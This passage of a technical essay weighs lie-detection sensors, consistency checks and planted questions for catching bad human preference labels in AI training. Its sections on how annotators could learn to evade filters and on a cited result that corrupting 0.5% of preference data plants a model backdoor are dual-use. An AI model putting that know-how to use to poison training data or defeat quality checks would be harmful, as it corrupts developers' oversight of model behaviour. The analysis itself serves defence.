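Rosenfeld and colleagues redesigned the test to resist countermeasures by separating the moment people recognise an item from the moment they have to make a decision about it. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (Murphy and Rissman, 2020) reports that the revised test still detected more than 80% of guilty people trained in a countermeasure, compared with over 90% without countermeasures. At first, countermeasure users could also be identified by their slower key presses, but people could learn to avoid this delay. Most of the research on the revised test comes from the laboratory that invented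 it.

In *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information test* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), 60 people stole a ring in a mock crime, and 30 of them learned a mental countermeasure. Another 30 were innocent. During the test, all of them saw the names of objects and denied recognising the ring. After each answer, a screen showed a "lie detector" verdict on whether they were telling the truth. For the ring and the neutral items, this verdict was random. The researchers measured one P300 when the object's name appeared and another when the verdict appeared.

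The countermeasure lowered the accuracy index of the first P300 from 0.82 to 0.69. The index of the second P300 was 0.80 without the countermeasure and 0.86 with it, presumably because guilty people still cared whether the machine had detected their lie about the ring. Each group had only 29 usable recordings, so the true value behind the 0.86 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.95. For all the brain measures combined, the countermeasure lowered the index from 0.87 to 0.79. A developer who didn't know which annotators used countermeasures would have to decide in advance whether to rely on the second P300 alone.

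This method would be hard to keep using for weeks because it depends on people believing the machine's verdicts. An honest annotator who was told half the time that they were lying would soon stop believing them. The test also took about 40 minutes and showed each object 60 times, so it couldn't check labels one by one.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen throughout the brain, did worse. *Lying in the scanner* (Ganis and colleagues, 2011) reports that fMRI detected deception in individual participants with 100% accuracy, but with only 33% accuracy when they used covert countermeasures. Murphy and Rissman describe another experiment, in which software used brain scans to classify whether people had seen a face before. Participants reduced its accuracy to chance with a simple mental strategy. The software judged each face from a single viewing, and a filter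 for labels would have to judge each pair of answers the same way.

### What people try without training, and who notices

Many people try to influence a test without being coached. In the 2001 experiment by Honts, Amato and Gordon, 192 people took a comparison question test about a theft of one dollar, which half of them had committed. Afterwards, 90% of the guilty participants and 46% of the innocent ones said they had tried at least one countermeasure. Most attempts were mental, such as imagining being somewhere else, and many others involved breathing.

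These attempts made no significant difference to guilty people's scores. Innocent people who tried something scored −3.9 on average, on the deceptive side of zero, while those who tried nothing scored +4.6. The attempts may have lowered innocent people's scores, or innocent people who were already tense may have been more likely to try something. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

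Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, also found that untrained countermeasures didn't help guilty people. 60% of guilty participants and none of the innocent ones reported trying countermeasures. The share of innocent people who use them therefore seems to vary widely, perhaps with what they have heard about the test.

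Experienced examiners failed to notice attempts to defeat the polygraph in a 1988 experiment, and a later experiment tested this more thoroughly. Three instructors from the US Department of Defense's polygraph school looked at the recordings and rated how likely each person was to have used a countermeasure. On average, their ratings did not correlate with what participants reported (−0.01), and the instructors agreed only weakly with one another (0.27). They concluded 44 times that someone had used a countermeasure, and 21 of those judgments were about innocent people.

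Examiners notice some physical countermeasures, as in the Polish mock theft. Celniak and colleagues report that, of the five recordings left out of the scoring there, three came from guilty people and two from innocent ones. The National Research Council says motion sensors can also detect some kinds of muscle tension, but it found no evidence that examiners can detect mental countermeasures.

Honest annotators may also use countermeasures, so a developer who detected them could not assume that the annotator was dishonest. Suppose that 2 of 100 annotators are dishonest and that annotators try countermeasures as often as participants in the 2001 study did. About 2 dishonest annotators and 45 honest ones would then use them. If the developer dismissed everyone who did, almost all of those dismissed would be honest.

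### How annotators could learn to pass

The volunteers in these experiments usually took one test and learned the result afterwards, if at all. An annotator works for weeks, and if she can see which of her labels the filter rejects, she can try different habits and keep the ones that get her labels accepted, even if she doesn't understand why they work.

Suppose the filter rejects half of her insincere labels, and some change in her behaviour would lower this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference at the usual 5% significance level, she needs about 90 insincere labels with the change and 90 without it:

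$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.7)}{(0.5 - 0.3)^2} \approx 90$$

If she makes 300 judgments an hour and lies on one in ten, she will have enough after six hours. Ten annotators who share their results would need less than 40 minutes each. She would have to test several habits before finding one that works, but she has weeks.

The developer could slow this down by not telling annotators which labels the filter rejects, but annotators would still see who loses their job. If dismissal rates differed as much as the rejection rates in the example, annotators would need to compare about 180 workers instead of 180 labels. One annotator couldn't do that, but members of an online forum for annotators might. If the developer pays only for accepted labels, annotators could also work out from each payment roughly how many labels the filter rejected. Secrecy would also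 hurt honest annotators, who couldn't correct a misunderstanding or challenge a wrong rejection.

Even if no saboteur learns to evade the filter, it will catch a smaller share of those who remain after dismissals than it did of the original group, because saboteurs who happen to show no skin conductance response will outlast the others.

Annotators can defeat the measurements more easily when they work from home. Japanese examiners watch the person throughout the test and tell anyone who keeps moving, sighing or sniffing to stop. An employer who relies on a webcam doesn't control the lighting, the camera's position or what happens outside the picture, and can't easily tell a poor recording from a deliberately spoiled one. Rejecting every poor recording will take work away from honest annotators with cheap cameras, but accepting them lets anyone avoid the check by submitting one.

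### The careless worker, the saboteur and the sincere believer

How much these experiments matter depends on what the annotator wants. A careless worker wants to finish quickly and only has to look busy, while a saboteur wants particular wrong labels to get through and may accept slower work to do it. The table shows how each could try to defeat the main signals. Apart from the P300 results, the entries are inferred from other tasks, since none of these experiments involved preference labels.

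| Signal | Careless worker | Determined saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Can pass by keeping her eyes on the text | Passes without trying if she reads both answers |
| Pupil size | Can imitate effort only by making some | May hide the effort of lying by making an effort on honest labels too |
| Skin conductance and heart rate | Has no lie to hide | Can probably weaken the difference after brief training |
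| Breathing | Has no lie to hide | Might control it directly |
| Error-related potentials | Has little to hide, because she isn't checking her choices | Has little to hide, because she pressed the key she meant to |
| P300 recognition test | Not relevant | Hard to beat in the revised versions, but reveals knowledge of a plot, not false labels |

A filter for careless work only has to make cheating more trouble than reading the answers. Gaze checks like the one on Mechanical Turk may not do this once workers know about them, because moving one's eyes over a text is easier than judging it. A worker could also look through both answers and then copy a chatbot's choice. The check will probably catch more careless workers before they know about it.

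A saboteur is harder to detect because she can choose when to lie. A filter that compares each annotator with herself needs her honest labels as a baseline. If she is restless or makes extra mental effort throughout the session, that baseline becomes less useful, much as a polygraph test does when someone reacts more strongly to the comparison questions. If she follows a fixed rule, such as always preferring the answer that names a painkiller, she may show little reaction when she lies.

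An annotator can sincerely give the same labels as a saboteur. Suppose she has taken a particular painkiller for years and believes that answers recommending it are better. She isn't lying and has no reason to use a countermeasure, so even a perfect lie detector would flag none of her labels.

In an fMRI experiment that Murphy and Rissman describe, people studied 200 faces and then saw them again in a scanner, mixed with 200 new ones. Software analyzing the scans could tell old faces from new ones 83% of the time when people remembered correctly, but did little better than chance when they were wrong. The scans mainly showed what people believed, so reading brain activity directly wouldn't help to check whether a person's memory is accurate.

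No sensor on the annotator can solve this problem, because any error lies in how well her belief matches the facts. A company that wanted AI systems to recommend its painkiller could therefore encourage satisfied customers to apply for annotation work, and might not need to bribe or train anyone.

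## Calculating how many flagged labels would really be bad

A filter can go wrong even when no annotator tries to defeat it. If bad labels are rare, most of the labels it flags will be good, because there are so many more good labels to flag by mistake. Bayes' theorem gives the size of this effect.

### Suspects and spies

Suppose a share *b* of all labels is bad, and the sensor has a sensitivity of *s* and a specificity of *c*. Of all labels, it then flags *bs* correctly and (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*) wrongly, so the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is

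$$\text{PPV} = \frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)(1-c)}$$

The same result is easier to use as odds:

$$\text{odds that a flagged label is bad} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{s}{1-c}$$

The first fraction depends only on the labels and the second only on the sensor. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, a flag multiplies the odds that a label is bad by 0.80/0.15, or about 5.3. If half the labels are bad, the odds that a flagged label is bad are therefore about 5.3 to 1, but if only 1 in 1,000 is bad, they are about 1 to 187.

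The National Research Council worked through two cases for a lie detector with an accuracy index of 0.90, set to catch 80% of liars. In the first, police test 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. The test flags 4,800 people, of whom 4,000 are guilty, so the positive predictive value is 83%. In the second, a government tests 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. The test flags 1,606 people, of whom 8 are spies, so it flags about 200 innocent people for each spy it catches.

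The government could set a stricter threshold that wrongly flags 39 loyal employees instead of 1,598. But the test would then catch only 2 of the 10 spies, and about 95% of the employees it flagged would still be innocent.

According to the National Research Council, the base rate affects the number of false flags per true one far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does. The number is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is guilty than when one in two is. The Council warns against taking its exact figures literally, because they depend on a simple model of how test scores vary. It also considers a polygraph very unlikely to reach an accuracy index of 0.90 in real screening.

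### A filter for 100,000 labels

Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference labels and a sensor with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity. If the sensor's scores follow normal curves, these rates correspond to an accuracy index of about 0.91, the figure polygraph supporters report for a full test.

If 2% of 100,000 labels are insincere and the rest are good, the sensor flags 1,600 of the 2,000 insincere labels. It also flags 15% of the 98,000 good ones, or 14,700. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged labels that are bad, is 1,600/16,300, or 9.8%. If 25% of the labels are bad, the same sensor flags 20,000 bad labels and 11,250 good ones, and the value rises to 64%.

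No experiment has shown that a sensor can judge single labels this well. The table adds two weaker sensors with the same specificity. One has an index of 0.67, the earlier estimate for a single polygraph comparison. The other has an index of 0.58, which is about as weak as the difference in reading time between chosen and rejected answers in the OpenAssistant experiment.

| Accuracy index | Sensitivity | Predictive value if 2% are bad | Predictive value if 25% are bad |
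|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 80% | 9.8% | 64% |
| 0.67 | 35% | 4.5% | 44% |
| 0.58 | 23% | 3.0% | 34% |

Flagging labels at random would give predictive values of 2% and 25%, so the weakest sensor is only slightly better than chance.

A stricter threshold raises the predictive value much more with a strong sensor than with a weak one. If the developer allows only 1% of good labels to be flagged, the sensor with an index of 0.91 still catches about 33% of the insincere ones. It flags about 650 insincere labels and 980 good ones, for a predictive value of 40%. At the same threshold, the weakest sensor catches only about 2% of insincere labels, and its predictive value rises only from 3% to 4%.

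### How many labels are really bad

The 2% is only an assumption, but there is some support for the 25%. Wu reports that researchers agreed with the annotators on 63% of comparisons in Anthropic's dataset. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and both people get it wrong independently with the same probability *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.63 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx 0.25$$

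Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's labels 56% of the time, which gives an error rate of about 33% by the same formula. But many comparisons have no right answer, so some of the disagreement will be a difference in taste rather than an error.

Software estimates vary much more. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, which looks for probable labeling errors, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in Anthropic's dataset and 48% in SHP. If all the flagged labels in SHP were wrong, the dataset's labels would be hardly better than chance. But the flags had no independent check, and such a program can easily mistake an unusual opinion or a close call for an error.

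Researchers can measure errors more directly when a task has its own scoring rule. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared people's preferences with the true reward in two robot-control datasets. The preferences contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in the other, which is worse than chance. Errors that common are unlikely to be slips, and people may have judged the robot by something other than what the reward measured.

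The closest evidence on how many labels are made with AI tools comes from surveys. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people a questionnaire about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded their keystrokes, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They suspected AI use in fewer than 10% of respondents on the recruitment site Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, although both groups had approval rates above 98%. They couldn't confirm these suspicions, and they counted anyone who seemed to have had help with even one written answer. Pasting a question into a chatbot also saves more work when the task is writing a paragraph than when it is pressing one of two keys. Still, the gap between the sites suggests that a developer can't rely on a base rate measured in someone else's workforce.

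*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who had paid crowd workers to write text, and 44 of 100 had noticed answers written by AI. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the other researchers may have received such answers without noticing. The survey doesn't show what share of the answers AI wrote.

Sabotage can do harm at much lower rates. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which corrupting 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. That would be 500 bad labels in a set of 100,000. The strong sensor would flag 400 of them along with 14,925 good labels, so its predictive value would be only 2.6%. But deleting all the flagged labels would cut the corrupted share to 0.12%, and a developer who feared a backdoor might accept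 losing 15% of the good data to achieve this. If half the saboteurs had learned to defeat the sensor, as about half of the trained volunteers did in the polygraph experiments, the corrupted share would fall only to about 0.35%.

The predictive value of 64% also depends on the sensor detecting every kind of bad label equally well. Suppose that 15,000 of the 25,000 bad labels are honest mistakes, which the sensor flags only as often as good labels. It would flag 8,000 of the 10,000 other bad labels, 2,250 honest mistakes and 11,250 good labels. The predictive value would fall to 48%, and if the developer deleted the flagged labels, 19% of the remaining labels would still be bad.

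### Deleting, relabeling and discounting

A developer who finds a suspicious label can delete it or pay someone else to judge the pair again. The next table compares these options for the strongest and weakest sensors, assuming that every bad label marks the wrong answer as better and that a careful second annotator gets 10% of pairs wrong.

| Bad labels at first | Accuracy index | Labels flagged | Bad share after deleting | Wrong share after relabeling |
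|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.91 | 16,300 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 0.58 | 15,160 | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| 25% | 0.91 | 31,250 | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| 25% | 0.58 | 17,000 | 23% | 21% |

When a quarter of the labels are bad, relabeling the pairs flagged by the strong sensor does nearly as well as deleting them and keeps 31,250 more labels. It also makes good use of the second annotator's time, since 20% of the labels would still be wrong if she judged 31,250 random pairs instead. The weak sensor helps only a little. Relabeling the pairs it flags leaves 21% of the labels wrong, compared with 22% for relabeling the same number of random pairs.

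When only 2% of labels are bad, having a second annotator relabel the flagged ones leaves the error rate about the same or raises it. She corrects most of the 1,600 bad labels that the strong sensor flags, but she also rejudges 14,700 good ones and gets a tenth of those wrong. The developer could instead ask two new annotators and change a label only if both disagree with it. If their errors are independent, they overturn only about 1% of the flagged good labels and correct 81% of the flagged bad ones. This takes 32,600 extra judgments and reduces the share of wrong labels from 2% to about 0.9%. With the weak sensor, 30,320 extra judgments would remove only about 230 wrong labels.

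In practice, new annotators may be wrong more than 10% of the time on flagged pairs, since many of these pairs are probably hard to judge. They may also share the first annotator's honest mistakes.

The National Research Council recommended that agencies use a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further. It noted that doctors can use an imperfect screening test when they have a more accurate one to follow it, but that no such follow-up test exists for the polygraph. Developers can often check a flagged label more accurately by asking a pharmacist.

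The third option is to keep the label but trust it less. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a way to do this by giving each label a reliability *w* between 0 and 1. The probability of the observed label is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \left(w - \frac{1}{2}\right)m$$

where *m* runs from −1, when the model confidently contradicts the label, to 1, when it confidently agrees. At *w* = 1 the model trusts the label fully. At *w* = 0 it treats the label as reversed, and at *w* = 0.5 the label has no effect, as if the developer had deleted it.

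Luo and colleagues estimate *w* without sensors, but the formula also shows when deletion makes sense. If the predictive value of a flag is 9.8% and every bad label picks the wrong answer, a flagged label is right 90% of the time. Its reliability should be 0.90, and deleting it wastes useful training information. If the predictive value is 64%, the reliability is 0.36, so the developer would learn more by partly reversing the label than by deleting it. But if the bad labels come from careless guessing and half of them are right by chance, a flagged label is right 68% of the time, and reversing it would do harm. The developer therefore needs to know what kind of fault the sensor detects as well as how often its flags are correct.

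### What bad labels cost and how much correction recovers

Reward models tolerate random label errors fairly well, at least as measured by how often they pick the better answer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with random ones, which made about a quarter of all labels wrong. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 84% to 76%. When all the labels were random, it was 53%, about the same as guessing. Scores on safety questions held up best, perhaps because those questions have clearer answers.

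In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), the accuracy of a training method designed to withstand noise fell only slightly, from 66.2% to 62.7%, when 30% of the labels were flipped. It fell to 58.8% when 40% were flipped.

The damage looks worse in the trained system's behaviour. Luo and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels in a set of 19,852 comparisons, then trained a small language model on them using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model directly from the labels without a separate reward model. To evaluate the result, they had a reward model compare its answers with those of a model trained on the original labels. A score of 50% would mean the two were equally good. The model scored 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

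Wu used damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, then scored the choices with an undamaged model. When half of the training labels were flipped, the choices were no better than random. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the choices were improving. The damaged models' scores also depended more on answer length.

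*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise in tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the training data grew.

Engineers can undo much of this damage without a sensor. Luo and colleagues' method treats labels as less reliable when the partly trained model contradicts them. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped, it scored between 53% and 55%, which is better than ordinary training on the original labels. But it flagged only 30–31% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the others, so between 24% and 50% of the labels it flagged were really flipped. By the normal-curve formula, those flagging rates correspond to an accuracy index of about 0.68, roughly the estimate for a single polygraph comparison.

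The good results obtained with flags of this quality may not mean that a weak sensor would help. Luo and colleagues also tested a rival method, PLC-DPO, which scored just as well even though its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. Both methods also beat ordinary training when no labels were flipped. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from trusting all labels a little less, not from identifying the wrong ones. If so, a sensor that finds random slips would add little to a system already trained this way.

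Errors that cluster on certain items are different, because the model can learn them as if they were real preferences. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated feedback in which the chance of an error varied from one answer to the next. They kept 5% of the labels clean and used these to estimate the error rate for each of the others. On HelpSteer, an uncorrected reward model had an R² of −0.19, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving every answer the average score. Correcting for a single overall error rate raised this to 0.10, and estimating a separate rate for each answer raised it to 0.34.

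The language models trained with these reward models also became safer. On one safety test, a model's score rose from 0.29 without correction to 0.52 with it. The best method tested without clean labels reached 0.43. Knowing where the errors were helped a lot in this experiment. A developer could add sensor readings to estimates of where the errors are, and use the clean labels to find out how far to trust them. But carefully checking 5% of 100,000 labels means checking only 5,000, fewer than a third of the number that the strong sensor flags when 2% are bad.

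Luo and colleagues also prove a limit that helps the case for sensors. Suppose a method already knows how strongly people prefer one answer, and has to decide from a single label whether someone flipped it. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely, its error rate is at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}$$

where *d* is the difference in reward between the two answers. On the warfarin pair, where nine people in ten prefer A, the minimum is 10%. On a pair that splits people 60 to 40, it is 40%. No analysis of the answers and the label can do better, however clever the software, but a sensor could in principle, because it records something about how the annotator made that particular choice. Unfortunately, close pairs are also where sincere annotators are most likely to show effort and doubt.

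### Adding up one annotator's flags

A sensor that can't identify single bad labels may also fail to identify bad annotators from their flag counts over thousands of labels, because honest people differ in how strongly they react.

Suppose the strong sensor flags 15% of honest annotators' labels on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people. A typical saboteur who falsifies 5% of her labels will have a flag rate of

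$$0.95 \times 15\% + 0.05 \times 80\% \approx 18\%$$

This is only about 3 points above the honest average, or a third of a standard deviation. If flag rates roughly follow a normal curve, the accuracy index for telling saboteurs from honest annotators is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{3.25}{10\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.59$$

Collecting more labels from each person hardly raises the index. With 100 labels per person, chance adds about 3.6 percentage points of variation to each flag rate. With 10,000 labels it adds less than half a point, but the 10-point spread between people remains, so the index stays at about 0.59. If all honest annotators had the same flag rate, 1,000 labels per person would raise the index to about 0.97.

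If 10 of a company's 500 annotators are saboteurs of this kind and it suspends everyone with a flag rate above 31%, it will suspend about 27 honest people and one saboteur.

Pooling works much better against people who falsify a lot, but this requires the strong sensor. With that sensor, someone who lies on half her labels would have a flag rate of about 48%, and the index would be 0.99. With the weakest sensor, the index would be 0.61 for her and 0.51 for someone who lies on 5% of her labels.

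Comparing each annotator only with herself removes stable differences between annotators, such as how fast they respond. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times, which tend to be shorter when a preference is stronger, and ranks each annotator's times only against her own. In simulations where annotators responded at different speeds, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as ordinary training to reach the same accuracy.

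The same approach would help a developer find which of an annotator's labels look unusual for her, but it wouldn't show whether she is more dishonest than her colleagues. If the developer sets each person's threshold so that the sensor flags 15% of that person's labels, every annotator has the same flag rate, so he can't use it to compare them. He could still notice a change, for example if one annotator's flags became more frequent after someone bribed her. But if she had falsified 5% of her labels since her first day, he would have no honest period to compare with.

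### Which good labels the filter removes

In the calculations so far, false flags fall on good labels at random. Deleting labels at random makes a dataset smaller but leaves its balance of opinion roughly the same. Real false flags would probably be more common on labels for upsetting topics or difficult pairs, and on labels from anxious people.

Suppose that 10% of the labels concern upsetting topics such as internal bleeding or suicide, and that the sensor wrongly flags 40% of these but only 12% of the rest. The overall false-flag rate is still about 15%. After the developer deletes the flagged labels, the share of labels on upsetting topics falls from 10% to 7%. He can correct this by giving the remaining labels on those topics more weight, if he knows which topics the sensor reacts to.

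The bias is harder to correct when it depends on which answer the annotator chose. Suppose 100 annotators judge the warfarin question sincerely, and 80 choose A while 20 choose B. Those who choose A have recognised a danger, so they react more strongly, and the sensor flags 40% of their labels. Those who choose B see nothing alarming, and the sensor flags 10% of theirs. Deleting the flagged labels leaves 48 for A and 18 for B. The fitted lead of A falls from ln(80/20), or 1.39, to ln(48/18), or 0.98, as though 73% of annotators preferred the safe answer instead of 80%. If the developer had deleted the same number of labels at random, the lead would have stayed at about 1.39. Giving this topic more weight doesn't help, because the remaining labels still understate the preference for A.

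Removing annotators can change the result too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this without sensors by removing annotators who often contradicted themselves. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The new verdicts may be better, since the annotators removed were unreliable. But a sensor that mostly removed anxious people could also shift the results without making them more reliable, especially if anxious people are more cautious about medical advice.

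False flags could also cause more false flags. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people whom others believe to be guilty may react the way examiners expect liars to. An honest annotator who learns that the filter has rejected many of her labels may feel suspected, and her tension could lead it to reject more. Her rising flag rate would look the same to the developer as that of an annotator who had started to lie.

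## How checks based on annotators' behaviour compare

Developers can also look for bad labels without a sensor. They can check whether annotators answer repeated questions consistently, match known answers and agree with one another, and they can measure how long each choice takes. These checks are cheap, so a sensor is worth its cost only if it finds bad labels that the checks miss.

### Asking the same question twice

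A developer can show an annotator the same pair of answers twice. If she first picks the warning about warfarin and later picks the cheerful answer, at least one of the labels reflects a slip, carelessness or an unsettled preference. Repeating a pair doesn't reveal an honest mistake, because an annotator who believes that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin will pick the cheerful answer both times. It also doesn't catch a saboteur who follows a fixed rule.

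The developer can reword the pair instead, for example by changing "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" to "I'm on warfarin. Is ibuprofen OK?" The annotator is then less likely to remember her first choice. If she changes her choice, she may have been responding to the wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. In their example, the repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also suggest writing reworded versions of 10–15% of items. For the most important datasets, they suggest having annotators redo 20–30% of the items after a week or two and interviewing some annotators about how they understood the instructions. These two steps raise the cost by at least half.

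Twenty repeats are enough to expose an annotator who always clicks at random, because she will match her earlier choice only about 10 times, compared with 18 for someone who is 90% consistent. But if only a fifth of her labels are random, she will match about 15 times, and about 4% of 90%-consistent annotators will do no better. The developer also learns more about the annotator than about her labels, since about 19 in 20 labels are never repeated.

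### How often annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four categories. A *non-attitude* comes from someone who has no view, and a *constructed preference* comes from someone who forms one on the spot. Both are kinds of unsettled preference. A *measurement artifact* results when the task fails, for example because the scale is confusing or the annotator didn't read the answer. A *genuine preference* is a real attitude, which normally stays the same when the question is repeated or reworded. An honest mistake would usually count as a genuine preference, because the annotator believes it.

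Researchers looked for contradictions in two datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale. In one of them, PRISM, people rated AI systems' answers. When the same person rated nearly identical exchanges, the ratings were at least 15 points apart in 20% of cases, and 27% of annotators had at least one such gap.

The other dataset is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was. 91% of annotators gave two similar requests ratings at least 15 points apart. This figure overstates the problem, because no two requests were identical and some similar ones differed in how harmful they were.

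Ghafouri and colleagues therefore examined seven pairs of similar requests. They judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two requests in these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But annotators as a group rated the first request 15 points higher, so some may have seen a real difference. The researchers considered one request worse in each of the other four pairs, but in 7.9% of responses, annotators rated the milder one more than 15 points higher.

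PRISM also contained 44 cases in which an annotator rated identical answers at least 15 points apart. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers based these classifications on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and didn't ask the annotators.

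### What happens when developers remove inconsistent annotators

To test the effect of filtering, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each annotator in the harm dataset an inconsistency score. It compared how much the annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random groups of that annotator's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the average rating by about 6.6 points.

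The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each request was harmful. This simulation produced the result mentioned earlier, that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict for 18.6% of requests. The detailed results list 17 flips when only the more consistent half of annotators voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Together these make 28 of 150 requests, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine both comparisons. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators flipped only 17 verdicts, or 11%.

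A reliable annotator can also score high on this measure. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous, so an annotator who carefully separates mild from severe requests about the same theme will give varied ratings and may look inconsistent. This could also help explain why the less consistent annotators were more lenient, since someone who gives high ratings only to the worst requests will have widely spread ratings in the most serious themes.

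In the study's statistical model, differences between themes also accounted for more than four times as much variance in the scores as differences between annotators. Annotators' age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the variation. A developer who discards all of an annotator's labels may therefore lose many sound ones, when the better remedy is to rewrite the questions on certain themes.

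Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect differences in how people read the instructions, such as whether "helpful" means informative or comforting. They also leave open whether filtering by consistency improves reward models.

### Planted questions

A developer can mix in pairs for which experts have already chosen the better answer. If the warfarin pair is one of these, it reveals an honest mistake that repetition would miss. The developer can then correct the annotator or stop sending her questions about drugs. But these pairs reveal honest mistakes only on the topics they cover.

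Planted questions also catch carelessness. Suppose an annotator must get at least eight of ten planted questions right. Someone who normally gets 95% right passes about 99% of the time, and someone who tosses a coin for every label passes about 5% of the time. An annotator who tosses a coin for half of her labels and gets 95% of the rest right passes about 45% of the time, so the developer needs more than ten questions to catch her reliably.

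Passing attention checks doesn't show that an annotator's preferences are settled. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the harm dataset excluded people who had failed them, yet some of the remaining annotators gave ratings 100 points apart to requests that the researchers considered equivalent.

Planted questions stop working when annotators recognise them, because a saboteur can then answer them honestly and falsify other labels. The questions usually need a clear right answer, which makes them look different from ordinary pairs, and workers can share them on a forum.

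### Agreement and runs of identical labels

Comparing the labels that different annotators give the same pair can reveal slips, carelessness and sabotage, because careful, honest annotators will usually disagree with a bad label. The comparison fails when most annotators make the same honest mistake, because an annotator who labels the pair correctly then looks unreliable.

High agreement can also be misleading, as *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) inadvertently illustrates. Three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral, with two further labels for unclear cases. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last.

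Agreement depended strongly on how far apart in time the students labeled a tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases alike. They recommend having annotators complete each batch within a set period. But the students spread their work over more days in the later batches, as tests and deadlines approached, so the delays may have resulted from declining effort. The 0.98 may also have come from annotators working side by side, since three people reached the same tweet within a minute of one another 901 times. The labeling software hid their labels from one another, but they could still have talked.

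The study also examined runs of identical labels, which can be a sign that an annotator has stopped thinking. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and the growth was clearest for two of the three students. But runs also occur by chance. The final labels were about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If tweets with these labels came in random order, the average run would be

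$$\frac{1}{1-(0.15^2+0.42^2+0.43^2)} \approx 1.6$$

A modest rise in the share of one label could therefore explain some of the growth.

Runs are easier to interpret with preference labels, because the developer can randomise which answer appears on the left. An honest annotator will then choose the same side ten or more times in a row about once in 1,000 labels. If each annotator gives 1,000 labels, about one in a thousand will have a run of 20 or more by chance. This check only catches people who keep clicking the same side, so an annotator can pass it by clicking at random.

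### Paying for truthful answers

*Peer prediction* is a family of payment schemes that reward annotators according to how their answers relate to other people's, so the developer doesn't need to know the right answers. Suppose an annotator and a colleague both judge one pair, and each also judges another pair alone. She earns 10 cents if they choose the same side on the shared pair, but loses 10 cents if they choose the same side on their separate pairs. Because of the deduction, she can't profit just by always clicking the side that other people click most.

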